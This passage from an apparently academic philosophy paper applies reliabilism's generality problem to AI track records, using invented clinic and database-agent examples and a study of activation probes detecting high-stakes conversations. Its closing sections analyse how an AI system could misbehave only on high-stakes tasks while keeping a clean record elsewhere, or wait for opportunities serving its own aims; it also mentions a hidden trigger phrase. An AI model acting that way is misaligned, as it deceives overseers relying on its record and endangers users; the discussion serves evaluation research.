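Dutant and Olsson prove that the rule fails as it stands. Suppose that each of the 380 medium-stakes tasks in the invented record was a question. The system answered 361 correctly, a success rate of 95%. Those 361 form a subtype with a success rate of 100%, so belonging to it is statistically relevant, and the rule requires splitting it off. The other 19 form a subtype with a success rate of zero. Any type that contains both true and false beliefs can be split in the same way, so the division stops only at types whose reliability is 100% or zero. Every true belief, even one that came from wishful thinking, then counts as reliably formed, and every false belief counts as unreliably formed.

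An example from Lyons shows the mistake. Someone "multiplies" two numbers by adding them. Among pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10, this gives the correct product for one pair in 100. The success rate rises to one in nine for pairs from 1 to 3, one in four for pairs from 1 to 2, and 100% for 2 × 2 alone. Because each narrowing changes the success rate, Beebe's rule keeps narrowing the type until it covers only 2 × 2. But someone who gets 4 for 2 × 2 this way is no more justified than someone who gets 6 for 3 × 3 by the same method.

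Dutant and Olsson consider several repairs, one of which is to count a factor only if it moves reliability across a threshold, say 90%. This doesn't help, because the true beliefs within an unreliable type always form a subtype above the threshold, and the false beliefs within a reliable type always form one below it. A better repair follows the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, whose solution to the reference class problem inspired Beebe's, and excludes subclasses that one can pick out only by referring to the outcome. That rules out "the 361 correct answers", but it still allows factors that have nothing to do with justification. Dutant and Olsson imagine that Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is usually right when there are maples nearby, so the repaired rule seems to count his method as reliable there, though it is a bad method. Likewise, a system that answered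 "continue" to every question about blood thinners would do very well on a ward where nearly every patient should continue. The ward is statistically relevant, and one can identify it without knowing the right answer for any patient, but the system's answer doesn't depend on anything about the patient.

The rule can also pick out more than one type. In a case adapted from another of Dutant and Olsson's examples, a system errs only on high-stakes questions with missing lab results. A low-stakes question with complete results then belongs to two types in which the system never errs: low-stakes questions and questions with complete results. Neither type includes the other, and only the first is defined by stakes. A defender of Beebe could merge them into "low-stakes questions or questions with complete results", but would have to explain why that combination counts as a type of process.

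Kampa tries to save the statistical approach by adding a condition. A statistically relevant factor can define a new type only if the narrower type also solves a narrower problem, uses a narrower procedure or runs on a narrower kind of cognitive system. Kampa argues that separating a method's true beliefs from its false ones changes none of these, so the collapse doesn't happen.

This may leave out the environment, since someone looking at a duck in fog seems to solve the same problem in the same way as someone looking at it in sunshine. Kampa replies that a problem is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and that fog changes the inputs. Seeing in good conditions is therefore a narrower problem than seeing in general. By the same reasoning, questions about blood thinners are a narrower set of inputs than medical questions, and Kampa's rule will separate Tuesday from Monday if the success rates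 differ. But the pair 2 and 2 is also a narrower set of inputs than all pairs of numbers, and if that is enough to make a narrower problem, adding is once again a perfect way to multiply. Kampa needs some limit on which sets of inputs define a problem. "Questions where a lot is at stake" might not meet it, since that set would include drug doses, bank transfers and database deletions, which have little else in common.

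Reliabilists can also refuse to look for a rule. Tolly defends reliabilists who deny that they owe critics an informative account of which process types are relevant. Like the externalist reply, this may save reliabilism, but the clinic still wouldn't know whether the renewals count towards Tuesday's belief.

### The same algorithm and the same parameter values

Lyons also uses algorithms to pick the process type, but not success rates. Under his rule, two process tokens belong to the same type if and only if they have the same complete algorithmic characterization and the same parameter values.

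An *algorithm* here is a step-by-step way of getting from inputs to outputs. One can multiply by looking up the answer in a large table, by repeated addition, or by the method most people learn at school, and these are three different algorithms even if their answers always agree. A *parameter* is a psychological variable that affects processing across a wide range of inputs and figures in psychological laws, such as attention, mood or the contrast of an image. (In machine learning, "parameters" means the numerical weights of a trained network.) Lyons avoids the collapse by excluding factors such as the day of the week and the truth of the resulting belief, which aren't parameters because they don't change how the mind gets from inputs to outputs.

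A difference in subject matter alone doesn't make the process different either. Lyons imagines a bird-watcher who uses a single algorithm to identify all birds but is unknowingly much better at some species than others. He accepts that her beliefs may all be equally justified. If her method is mostly good, she is highly justified even about species it consistently gets wrong.

Some reliabilists reject this verdict, and Lyons admits some initial sympathy with them. He defends it with the case of multiplying by adding. He thinks that if we don't credit a bad method for its occasional successes, we shouldn't penalise a good method for its occasional failures. He adds that lasting differences in accuracy usually come with differences in parameters. For example, the bird-watcher might check seven features to identify a blue jay but only two to identify a crow, in which case the processes are different.

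The corresponding verdict for the clinic is alarming, because if blood thinners are just another subject, which the process handles exactly as it handles blood-pressure tablets, then Tuesday's belief is as well justified as Monday's, even if the system gets every question about blood thinners wrong. Whether the process does handle both in the same way depends on what "the process" includes.

### Whether the machine is part of the process

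In this process, the machine produces an answer, and the doctor reads and believes it. Philosophers who count only the doctor's part will usually say that she does the same thing on both days.

One argument in the literature is that every main cognitive rule except Beebe's assigns AI testimony to a coarse type, where *AI testimony* means forming beliefs by accepting a system's outputs. The argument assumes that the user knows little more than what the system output and that somebody tested the system. On Comesaña's rule, her evidence is always that the system produced that output. On Jönsson's and Olsson's rules, an onlooker would describe what she does in the same words every time. On Lyons's rule, she follows the same steps each time, and whatever makes the system more or less accurate in a particular case is hidden from her, so it can't affect her thinking. The Monday and Tuesday cases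 therefore belong to one type. Anyone who still wants to deny that the renewals support Tuesday's belief has to do so in another way, such as by measuring the type's reliability over only some of its instances.

The argument fits the many users who accept whatever appears on the screen without checking it. It is less convincing for a doctor who reads Tuesday's answer slowly and checks it against the patient's chart because a mistake could be fatal. Her attention is different, and attention is one of Lyons's parameters, so high stakes can change the type even if only the human part of the process counts.

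Counting only the human part also leads to a strange result. Lyons considers an uncle who gets his views on immigration from Fox News. On Lyons's rule, the channel is part of neither the algorithm nor the parameters, although the uncle's fondness for it may be a parameter value. By the same reasoning, if the doctor trusts an excellent AI system and a terrible one equally and reads their answers in the same way, accepting either one's answers is the same process. The track record of one system would then be only part of the record for that process.

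The argument for coarse types avoids this result by adding that the AI system also runs the same algorithm every time, but that makes the machine part of the process. It then seems arbitrary to count the machine's algorithm but leave out every variable that affects how the machine works, on the grounds that the user can't see them. Most people can't see their own parameters either, and hardly anyone knows, for example, how sharply tuned their mental template for a crow is.

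Reliabilists have long asked whether a belief-forming process can extend beyond the believer. In 1979 Goldman suggested restricting processes to events within the believer's nervous system, though he later admitted, in a remark Olsson quotes, that some of his own examples broke this restriction. Lyons mentions Sanford Goldberg's idea that psychological processes can span more than one person, so that a speaker's thinking would be part of how a listener forms a belief. This idea is harder to apply when the speaker is an AI system, because Lyons's parameters have to figure in psychological laws, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a machine. There is less room for choice about the process when the system acts on its own. If it cancels a prescription without needing a doctor's approval, the process that succeeds or fails is the machine's.

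### Lyons's rule with the machine included

Suppose the machine's processing counts. Described as arithmetic, a typical neural network puts every input through much the same multiplications and additions, layer by layer. On that description the algorithm never changes, so two runs could differ in process type only if their parameter values differed. Lyons's examples suggest a higher level of description, since he counts fast, rule-of-thumb reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning as different algorithms. He also wants the *complete* characterization, down to the steps that the hardware carries out directly. Psychologists have a settled practice for deciding when two tasks involve different processes in the brain, but there isn't much of one yet for AI systems, so whether two tasks count as the same process depends on how the system works and partly on how people choose to describe it.

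The types are fairly clear in some cases, such as a system that answers routine questions at once but consults a drug database and works through the risks at length when it classifies a question as dangerous. Monday's and Tuesday's answers then come from different algorithms, or at least from processing of different depth, so they belong to different types. The renewals record only the quick process. The slow one may well be better. If so, the clinic's record understates how far the clinic can rely on the system for blood thinners.

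A system might instead have an internal variable that tracks how much is at stake and makes the system more cautious across many kinds of task. If this effect is general and lawlike enough, stakes are a parameter, and the types differ again. Lyons doesn't require a parameter to affect reliability, so the types differ even if the extra caution doesn't change accuracy. Two uses of a system can therefore belong to different types and still be equally reliable. On this rule, if the process changes with the stakes, the clinic needs an argument for the transfer, though there may be one.

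Another system might give a question about a blood thinner no special treatment, but do badly on such questions because few appeared in its training data. This is the bird-watcher's case, and there seems at first to be only one type, whose high reliability hides the failures. Lyons could answer that similarity to a stored template is one of his parameters, and that an AI system's equivalent might be how closely a question resembles its training examples. Rare questions would then belong to a different type from common ones. But this would divide questions by rarity rather than by stakes, and a rare question can have low stakes.

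The rule's result is hardest to accept for a system with a hidden quirk, such as giving dangerous advice when someone types an odd phrase. Lyons holds that a strange one-off influence on a process doesn't change its type, even if it changes the outcome, so a system that is 99.9% reliable overall would still count as 99.9% reliable when someone types the phrase. That figure would not carry over if the phrase triggered a separate algorithm. For Lyons, two abilities use separate algorithms if one could be destroyed without the other. He thinks, for example, that nobody could destroy a person's ability to recognise dogs by sight without also destroying the ability to recognise cats, so the two share an algorithm. Researchers can test this far more easily on a neural network than on a brain, by disabling parts of the network and seeing which abilities survive.

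Stakes also come in degrees. If every slight difference in stakes changes a parameter value, Tuesday's process may have no other actual instances. Lyons has two answers to this kind of worry. One is to group the values into ranges, provided the ranges are set in advance and in general. The other is that reliability depends on what *would* happen in similar cases as well as on what has happened. For example, a coin that is only ever flipped once isn't biased just because it lands heads. The clinic can't observe what would have happened, so it has to use ranges and decide how wide to make them.

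### Judgements that rest on complex evidence

All these rules assume that one of a belief's many process types would give the right verdict. Baker-Hytch denies this for what he calls *complexly based* beliefs, which a person infers from a complicated body of evidence. If he is right, no rule can succeed for such beliefs.

His example is a historian, Richard, who concludes that an ancient king called Alberich freed the Mythrian slaves. A careful chronicler reports that the Mythrians gained their freedom around that time and moved to a region called Dorn, where archaeologists have found coins and pots inscribed "We thank Alberich". Another chronicler complains that Alberich gave away the kingdom's most valuable commodities, and a pamphlet of the period uses "commodities" to mean Mythrian slaves. Richard's conclusion is true, and he has excellent evidence for it.

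But an assassin's crossbow bolt had once missed Alberich by millimetres. If it had hit, the slaves would have rebelled and escaped to Dorn by themselves. Richard would have found different evidence, including monuments to freedom and a tomb inscription about the king's wish to free the Mythrians. He would have drawn the same conclusion from this weaker evidence, and the conclusion would have been false.

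Baker-Hytch sees only two ways to describe Richard's process. If the description leaves out the specific evidence, the type is something like inferring the best explanation from archaeological finds and manuscripts. That type includes both the excellent inference and the mediocre one, so it has the no-distinction problem. If the description includes the evidence, the type is inferring from exactly those four items. Almost any change in the history would have left Richard with different evidence, so the type would occur in hardly any other circumstances in which to measure its reliability. Baker-Hytch compares this to judging whether a car starts reliably by looking only at starts in a garage between 18 and 22 degrees, just after a mechanic has checked it. He suggests that reliabilists may have to retreat to simple cases, such as reading the time from a watch.

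A belief that comes from an AI system is simple or complex depending on whether the machine is part of the process. If it isn't, a doctor who just accepts the system's answer is doing something very like reading a watch, and Baker-Hytch's argument doesn't apply to her. If the machine's processing counts, then Tuesday's answer may rest on the patient's age, kidney function, history of strokes, other drugs and type of operation. Two patients might both get the answer "stop", one based on recent tests that all agree and the other based on a single old note. The process type "weighing up a patient's file" covers both patients, while "inferring from exactly these entries" covers only one.

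Some descriptions fall between the two in Baker-Hytch's dilemma, so the dilemma is weaker than he makes it. For inference, Lyons suggests parameters such as the number of premises and how easily the conclusion follows from them. One could similarly sort an AI system's answers by how many independent test results it used, how recent they were, and how often it gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. These features don't name particular items of evidence or simply mean "good evidence", so the resulting types would be fairly narrow, repeatable and still reliabilist. It is unclear whether they would match people's intuitions about Richard, since his two bodies of evidence are similar in size and kind. For the clinic, it would be enough if the success rate differed between the groups of answers and stayed steady within each group.

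Grave decisions tend to rest on complicated evidence, so even these intermediate types may contain few past cases. Unlike Richard, who can't repeat his research with a fresh mind, the clinic can run the system a thousand times on the file of Tuesday's patient, but that would show only how consistent its answers are. There is only one right answer for this patient, so if the system outputs "stop" every time, it is always right or always wrong, and the single-case problem remains.

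## Measuring reliability over a limited range of cases

A reliabilist who can't find a suitable narrow type can instead keep the broad type and measure its reliability over only some of its instances, called the *range of evaluation*. Even if Monday's and Tuesday's acceptances both belonged to one process type, accepting this system's answers, the blood-pressure renewals could then fall outside the range and might not count towards the reliability of Tuesday's belief about the blood thinner.

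Reliabilists have usually assumed that every instance counts, whether in the actual world alone or in some wider set of possible worlds. AI systems provide an argument against this:

1. People can form justified beliefs by accepting what an AI system outputs.
2. For a given system, all these acceptances belong to one broad process type.
3. Over all its possible inputs, the system is unreliable.
4. So if reliabilism is true, what justifies these beliefs is the system's reliability over a smaller range of inputs.

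Most of the cognitive rules for picking types support premise 2, at least when the user sees only the output. The evidence for premise 3 comes mainly from image classifiers of the late 2010s. These programs process an image as a grid of numbers, and a great many possible grids look like static. Few classifiers had a category for nonsense, so they gave static some other label. Slight changes to a photograph could make a classifier label a yellow bus an ostrich, and sometimes changing a single pixel caused an error. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested a classifier on unaltered vehicles in many positions. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter perfectly from the usual angles, but it labelled an overturned bus a snowplow and a scooter doing a wheelie a parachute. It got 97% of the possible poses wrong.

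These systems are long out of date, but the argument needs only one system that people could justifiably trust on ordinary pictures even though it failed on most possible pictures. A better objection is that premise 3 sets an absurd test, since human eyesight would also do badly over every possible pattern of light. Goldman had realistic situations in mind. If we count only the inputs that users actually submit, images of static and of overturned buses hardly affect the system's measured reliability.

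Face classification is harder to dismiss. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs that classified faces by gender, and found accuracy of around 99% for white men but as low as 65.3% for the group with the worst results. All the faces were ordinary ones of the kind users would submit. On an even mixture of the two groups, a program with those rates would be right about 82% of the time, which is a poor guide to its accuracy on either group. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a similar difficulty in comparing an AI system with doctors. The system might do better than the doctors across the whole population but worse in the local community or among patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to the others.

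### Similar content and similar input

One proposal defines the range relative to the particular belief, using two limits. The first is on content. If a classifier outputs "hammer", the range includes the cases in which it outputs "hammer" and those in which "hammer" would have been correct. A classifier's reliability can vary a good deal with content. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that some classifiers were good at recognising teapots, cats and hammers but bad at recognising screens and printers.

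Suppose the clinic's system has advised stopping a blood thinner 40 times, 38 of them correctly, and has missed another 12 patients who should have stopped. The range for a "stop" answer then contains 52 cases, and the system got 73% of them right. Counting only its "stop" answers gives 95%. The 73% figure seems an odd measure of whether Tuesday's belief is justified, because the missed patients don't affect how likely a "stop" answer is to be true. It makes more sense as a measure of whether to use the system at all, since the missed patients might bleed to death.

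The second limit is on input: the range includes only inputs close to the actual one. This requires a measure of distance, and one candidate comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017):

dist(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ is the value of feature *k* in one input, such as a patient's age, and x′ₖ is its value in the other. MADₖ is the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far its values typically lie from their median. If patients' ages typically lie 10 years from the median, two patients 20 years apart differ by 2 units on age. Dividing by MADₖ keeps a feature with large values, such as income, from outweighing the others. The range includes only plausible changes to the input, so it may include a face with a different nose but not one with a third eye.

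The proposal sets no cut-off distance. The range has to be wide enough that adding two numbers doesn't count as a reliable way to multiply them just because it gives the right answer for 2 × 2, and nobody may choose the range by looking at where the system succeeds.

Both limits exclude most of Tuesday's renewals, because "renew" and "stop" are different answers and the files mention different drugs. So the clinic's record provides little evidence about blood thinners, as a narrower type would also imply. The clinic can reach this conclusion without considering the stakes.

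### Wider ranges and normal conditions

In *Transglobal Reliabilism*, Henderson and Horgan (2006) widen the range instead. On their view, a process justifies beliefs only if it would be reliable across a wide variety of environments that are possible given our experience. They support this with an example of two people in a region full of barn façades, which look like real barns from the road. All the yellow buildings there happen to be real barns, and the façades are other colours. Athena has long experience of barns but mistakes many of the façades for real ones. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now believes that every yellow building is a barn. Fortuna's method works better in this region, yet Athena seems justified and Fortuna doesn't.

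This standard looks too strict. Some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak, which works well in their own surroundings but would fail in many others. The AI systems that people justifiably rely on would also fall short of the standard. Defenders of a smaller range say that Fortuna's problem is luck, and also require that reliability not be accidental. An AI system can meet this requirement through training, since it is no coincidence that a classifier does well on pictures like those it learned from.

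The requirement's defenders rely on it heavily but have yet to explain it. Fortuna's success isn't a fluke like a run of heads, because her rule would also work on other yellow buildings in the region. Much the same is true of the system that answers "continue" for every patient on its ward. Athena's case is also awkward for the smaller range. If the whole range consists of façades, her beliefs are unjustified despite all her experience, a result that the proposal's defenders accept.

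In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham measures reliability in normal conditions, meaning the conditions in which a thing acquired its function. A thing's function is whatever past effect helps explain why it exists now. Hearts exist because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function. On his account in *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), a belief-forming process gives a person justification when it works normally and has the function of reliably producing true beliefs. Functions can come from learning as well as natural selection, so a trained AI system could presumably have one.

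An AI system's normal conditions are less clear. They might be conditions like those in the training data, but training data can omit ordinary situations. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues found that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign, and drivers do come across damaged signs. Normal conditions might instead be those the designers intended. Beddor allows for functions that derive from intentions, such as a fuel gauge's function of showing the fuel level. But designers can intend far more than a system can do, or far less. The developers of the language model GPT-3 were apparently surprised by how many tasks it could handle. An everyday notion of "normal" would count all ordinary faces together, which brings back the problem with the gender classifiers.

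If a system acquired its function on low-stakes tasks, high-stakes ones may fall outside its normal conditions. On Graham's theory, beliefs based on the system could then have one grade of warrant, his preferred word for justification, but lack the next. The first grade requires only that the process work as it did when it acquired its function. A person's perceptual beliefs keep this grade even if she is a brain in a vat and a computer is feeding her illusions. The second grade also requires normal conditions. By analogy, beliefs based on the clinic's system could keep the first grade but lose the second when the clinic moved it from renewals to blood thinners. Patients need the second, because beliefs can have the first even if the system is wrong most of the time.

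### Whether stakes belong in the distance measure

Stakes don't affect the distance formula's result unless someone includes them as a feature. Suppose an AI agent receives two requests from engineers at the same company, worded identically except for the number of records and which database they are in. One is to delete 40,000 old records from the test copy of a database, where a mistake would cost $20 to repair. The other is to delete 41,000 from the live database, where a mistake would cost $2 million.

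If the number of records in a request typically lies 10,000 from the median, these two requests are 0.1 units apart, and a test deletion is excellent evidence about the live one. If we add the cost of a mistake as a feature, and this cost typically lies $20 from its median, the requests are about 100,000 units apart, and no test deletion is close to the live one. If we instead measure cost in powers of ten, the two costs differ by five powers, so with a typical deviation of half a power, the requests are about 10 units apart.

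Someone may still have to choose a weight by hand for a yes-or-no feature such as "live database". If fewer than half of the recorded requests involved a live database, the feature's median is "no" and its median deviation is zero, so the formula divides by zero. This happens when the record consists mostly of minor tasks.

One reason to leave stakes out is that they are facts about consequences, which the agent may be unable to detect. If the two requests had been identical and nothing else had distinguished the databases, the agent would have handled both the same way, apart from some randomness. Its record on test copies would then have been good evidence about the live database. But here the words "test" and "live" distinguish them. The bus misclassified as an ostrich shows how much a small change in input can matter. Reading "live" might make an agent more or less careful, and the formula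 can't predict which.

The agent's vendor will probably want to leave stakes out when defining the range of cases, and a cautious customer will want to include them. The agent's performance on live databases can't settle the disagreement. A vendor who leaves stakes out because the agent does equally well there is assuming what the record was supposed to show, and a customer who includes them because it does worse is using the failures to choose the range. Goldman faced a similar difficulty with his 1986 theory, which measured reliability in worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. As Graham recounts, Goldman gave it up two years later, partly because it was unclear whose beliefs counted as "ours".

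*Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) adjusts reliabilism's standard of similarity between beliefs to fit clear cases. In one example, Una and Bianca each measure the temperature on Mars with a reliable thermometer, but Bianca ignores a second reading that disagrees with her first. Their beliefs would be false in exactly the same situations, but only Una's seems justified. The paper therefore proposes that ignored evidence can affect which beliefs count as similar. This method is reasonable for philosophers who already have a verdict about Bianca, but the customer is still trying to reach one about the live database.

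Engineers can weight stakes without begging the question if they choose the weight in advance and base it on separate cases. They could give the agent pairs of requests that differ only in what is at stake, see whether its conduct changes, and then apply the resulting weight when measuring its reliability on a new set of tasks. This works only if the agent responds to staged stakes as it would to real ones.

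### Which period counts

A range of evaluation also covers some period of time. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, complains that reliabilists rarely specify that period. They say that a reliable process performs well enough, but not whether performance in the distant past or the future counts, so they haven't explained how performance determines reliability. He regards this as separate from the generality problem, because even if the relevant type is visual experience in poor light, we still need to know which instances to include.

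Suppose the clinic's system made eight mistakes in its 8,000 renewals, three of them in the 7,500 before a software update and five in the 500 since. Frise considers five possible windows, which give the clinic different answers:

| Window | Outputs that count | The system's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | All outputs so far | 0.1% |
| Proximate | Outputs close to the present | 1%, if this means since the update |
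| Period | Outputs within a fixed period | 0.04%, if the period ended at the update |
| Opportune | All outputs up to a special date, such as the system's retirement | Not yet known |
| Enduring | All outputs up to each moment of use, with a good enough rate at every moment | Not yet known |

He argues that none of these works. If a process is on the threshold of reliability, a single true or false output can decide whether all the beliefs it produces are justified. On the historical and proximate windows, justification can also come and go for no apparent reason. As Maria watches the sun set, her belief that it is still setting could suddenly become unjustified because of other people's errors. Reliabilists could also learn too much by reflection alone. Anyone who knew that reliabilism was true and that perception justified beliefs could deduce that, within the relevant window, people won't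 spend most of their time in machines that feed them illusions.

Tolly (2019), in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, replies that reliabilists have reasonable time windows to choose from, and that the versions of the argument that rule out all of them rely on controversial premises. A reliabilist can also treat reliability as a propensity, a built-in tendency not defined by any particular set of outcomes. Frise objects that we would then have no good way to discover the propensity, because using past performance as evidence again requires choosing a period.

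The clinic can accept a sharp threshold, since it has no reason to treat error rates of 0.99% and 1.01% very differently. It does, however, have trouble estimating the true error rate, because the outputs since the update are the most relevant but also the fewest. Five mistakes in 500 outputs are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%.

It can also be unclear when a single use of the system begins. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that one event can complete several processes of different lengths. When he reaches a friend's apartment in New York, he completes both a walk from the subway and a journey from Michigan, and he might be good at the first but not the second. A doctor's belief completes a process that began when she read the system's answer, and also a longer one that began when a nurse typed in the patient's details and that alone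 includes the nurse's typing errors.

His hardest case bears directly on track records. Someone sees a device's reading, believes it, and infers that the device was accurate. Each step looks reliable, but together they check the device only against its own reading. A clinic would do the same if it counted unchecked renewals as successes because it believed the system's answers.

### Changes in the world and in the system

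A system can become unreliable without anyone altering it. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, programs that forecast demand for products were suddenly wrong, because people were buying far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud detectors had learned to treat sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious, but they no longer were. Engineers call it *concept drift* when the patterns a system learned no longer hold. Hatherley gives less dramatic medical examples. A hospital might change its record-keeping software, or wealthier people might move into the area. A celebrity's diagnosis might send many more patients to be tested for a rare disease. In each case, the system's track record is still accurate about past patients but is weaker evidence about the next one.

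Developers often respond by updating the system, and an update can replace the process while the system keeps its name. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same information for two patients who are alike in every relevant respect, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses for such patients on the same day if they have updated their copies of the system on their own data. Even presenting the same training data in a different order can change the model substantially. A clinic's record for its system may therefore combine several short records of different processes. A developer who argues that the new version closely resembles the old one needs separate evidence for that claim.

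One possible measure is the *compatibility score* of Bansal and colleagues (2019), the proportion of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version answered 990 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 995 correctly. If the old version got all five of the new version's mistakes right, the compatibility score is 985/990, or 99.5%. The update has halved the error rate and kept nearly all of the old correct answers, but if only five of the 1,000 questions were grave, the new version could have got all five wrong.

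## When a difference in stakes is a difference in process

Whether a clinic should separate grave tasks from minor ones depends partly on how stakes affect its system's performance. Sometimes stakes only change how much harm an error does. A nurse may use the same thermometer on a healthy visitor and on a baby with a suspected infection. A wrong reading could be fatal for the baby, but it is no more likely, because the thermometer works the same way on both. A thousand accurate readings from visitors are therefore good evidence that the baby's reading is accurate.

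A thermometer that is accurate at 37 degrees may be less accurate at 40, and the baby's temperature may be 40. If so, the stakes themselves still don't affect the thermometer's accuracy, but they are correlated with temperature, which does.

Grave tasks tend to be harder than minor ones. They may also be longer, and rarer, so a system has had fewer examples to learn from. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and one wrong step ruins the task, it will complete a ten-step task 99% of the time but a 500-step task only 61% of the time. Grave tasks may also be harder to check. An agent that edits a test copy of a database can run its change, see the error and correct it, but a mistaken bank transfer may have gone through before anyone notices. A system with these weaknesses does worse on grave tasks, but it would do equally badly on a minor task that was just as hard, unfamiliar,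 long and difficult to check.

A *stakes-responsive system*, by contrast, changes its conduct with what it takes to be at stake, even if the other features of the task stay the same. A pharmacist who reads the label twice when a drug is dangerous responds to stakes in this way, so her record with vitamins understates her reliability with dangerous drugs. The error runs in the other direction for a bookkeeper who handles petty cash honestly for years and then steals a large payment, because his petty cash record overstates his reliability with large payments. Such a system can respond only to signs of what is at stake, such as a label that marks a database as live.

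A difference in stakes is itself a difference in process only in a system that responds to stakes, because stakes then act as one of Lyons's parameters or trigger a separate algorithm.

### Screening off

Let *F* stand for failure, *S* for the stakes of a task and *X* for its other features, such as difficulty and length. These features *screen off* stakes from failure if

P(F | S = s, X = x) = P(F | X = x)

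for every level of stakes *s* and every combination of features *x*. In other words, once someone knows how hard and how long a task is, learning what is at stake doesn't change the probability that the system will fail.

A thermometer used over the same range of temperatures at all stakes meets a stronger condition, P(F | S = s) = P(F). Its failure rate doesn't vary with the stakes, even if we know nothing else about the readings, so its low-stakes record applies fully at high stakes.

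If stakes are screened off but grave tasks have different features, the record transfers after an adjustment. An evaluator finds the failure rate for each kind of task at low stakes and weights it by how common that kind is at high stakes:

P(F | S = high) = Σₓ P(F | S = low, X = x) × P(X = x | S = high)

In the invented record of 10,000 tasks, the system failed 0.5% of low-stakes tasks and 5% of medium-stakes ones. Suppose someone also sorts these tasks by difficulty.

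| Stakes | Easy tasks | Failures | Hard tasks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,200 | 8 | 400 | 40 |
| Medium | 190 | 0 | 190 | 19 |

The system failed one hard task in ten at both low and medium stakes, and almost never failed an easy one. Its failure rate was ten times higher at medium stakes only because half of those tasks were hard, compared with about 4% of the low-stakes ones. If 16 of the 20 high-stakes tasks were also hard, the low-stakes record, adjusted for difficulty, predicts a failure rate of about 8% at high stakes, sixteen times the unadjusted figure. The system succeeded on all 20 high-stakes tasks, but that doesn't refute the prediction, because it would happen about 18% of the time if the prediction were correct.

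The prediction depends almost entirely on the 400 hard tasks, even though the 9,200 easy ones make up most of the record. The adjustment is impossible if every grave task takes 500 steps and no minor task takes more than 50, because the minor tasks then provide no failure rate for tasks of that length. It is also impossible if nobody recorded the feature that matters.

For a stakes-responsive system, the record may not transfer at all. Even if the system fails one hard task in ten at low stakes, its failure rate on equally hard tasks at high stakes could be anything from zero to 100%. The agreement between low and medium stakes in the table is some evidence that stakes themselves make no difference, but it is weak evidence against a change that happens only above a certain level of stakes.

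### Whether language models register stakes

A system can respond to stakes only if its internal state varies with them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for such variation in Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it recalculates at every layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that receives only these numbers. If a probe can separate high-stakes conversations from low-stakes ones, the activations contain easily extracted information about stakes.

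The researchers counted a conversation as high-stakes if the text indicated that the model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the training examples. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in various tones, lengths, styles and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped texts rated 4 to 7, texts GPT-4o was unsure about, and texts that a simple word-counting program could classify from giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

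The researchers trained the probes on layer 31 of the model's 80 layers. In most of their experiments, they used a probe that gives each token two scores, one for how high-stakes it looks and one for how much weight it should have, and then averages the stakes scores using those weights. In one text, the word "jammer" looked high-stakes, but "research" and "purposes" received more of the weight, so the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

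The probes were tested on about 6,500 texts from six existing datasets, which included medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests to use software tools. Their average AUROC was above 0.91, which means that a probe gives a random high-stakes text a higher score than a random low-stakes text more than 91% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The probes performed about as well as a separate, medium-sized language model reading each text, but they needed roughly a millionth of the computation because the monitored model had already calculated the activations.

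The probe's mistakes also show that it was partly tracking how serious a text sounds. It classified a message as high-stakes when the writer had collected a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Conversely, it could classify a high-stakes text as low-stakes if the text contained jokes or asked for "responsible money laundering". GPT-4o labelled both the training and test material, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned the concept of high stakes reflected in GPT-4o's labels rather than a broader one, although human annotators largely agreed with those labels.

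### From registering stakes to acting on them

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Someone could train a program to estimate patients' ages from their x-rays, but that wouldn't mean the x-ray machine treats older patients differently. A message about surgery differs from one about dinner plans in many ways, and any model that processes the words will reflect some of those differences internally. An unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the model lacks the information either, because it may be there in a form that a simple classifier can't extract.

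To find out whether stakes affect a model's conduct, researchers have to experiment. They could alter the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the model becomes more or less careful, or reword a task so that only the stakes differ, as some behavioural experiments do. Even if conduct changes, the failure rate may not. For example, a model might add a warning to its answer about a blood thinner and still give the same answer.

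The probe's error rates suggest how hard it would be for a system to misbehave only at high stakes. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of low-stakes texts, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If a system misbehaved whenever an equally accurate internal signal marked a task as high-stakes, then over the invented record of 10,000 tasks it would misbehave on about nine of the 20 high-stakes tasks and about 100 of the others. Anyone who checked the low-stakes tasks would see most of its misconduct. To keep a clean record on those tasks, the system would need a more accurate signal or would need to misbehave only in the clearest high-stakes cases. A capable model may well have a better signal, since the probe used one layer of a 2024 model and a very simple rule.

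In this research, "stakes" means potential harm to people. McKenzie and colleagues leave to future work the detection of situations that are "high-stakes for the AI itself". A system with aims of its own would respond to what it could gain, which may have little to do with how much people could lose. It might gain nothing from the question about a blood thinner, even though the patient could be seriously harmed, and a great deal from a routine request to update access permissions. For decades, economists have studied human agents with hidden aims, and their models show how far a record of good conduct can be trusted when the agent may be waiting for a better opportunity.

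### Sobel's theory of credibility

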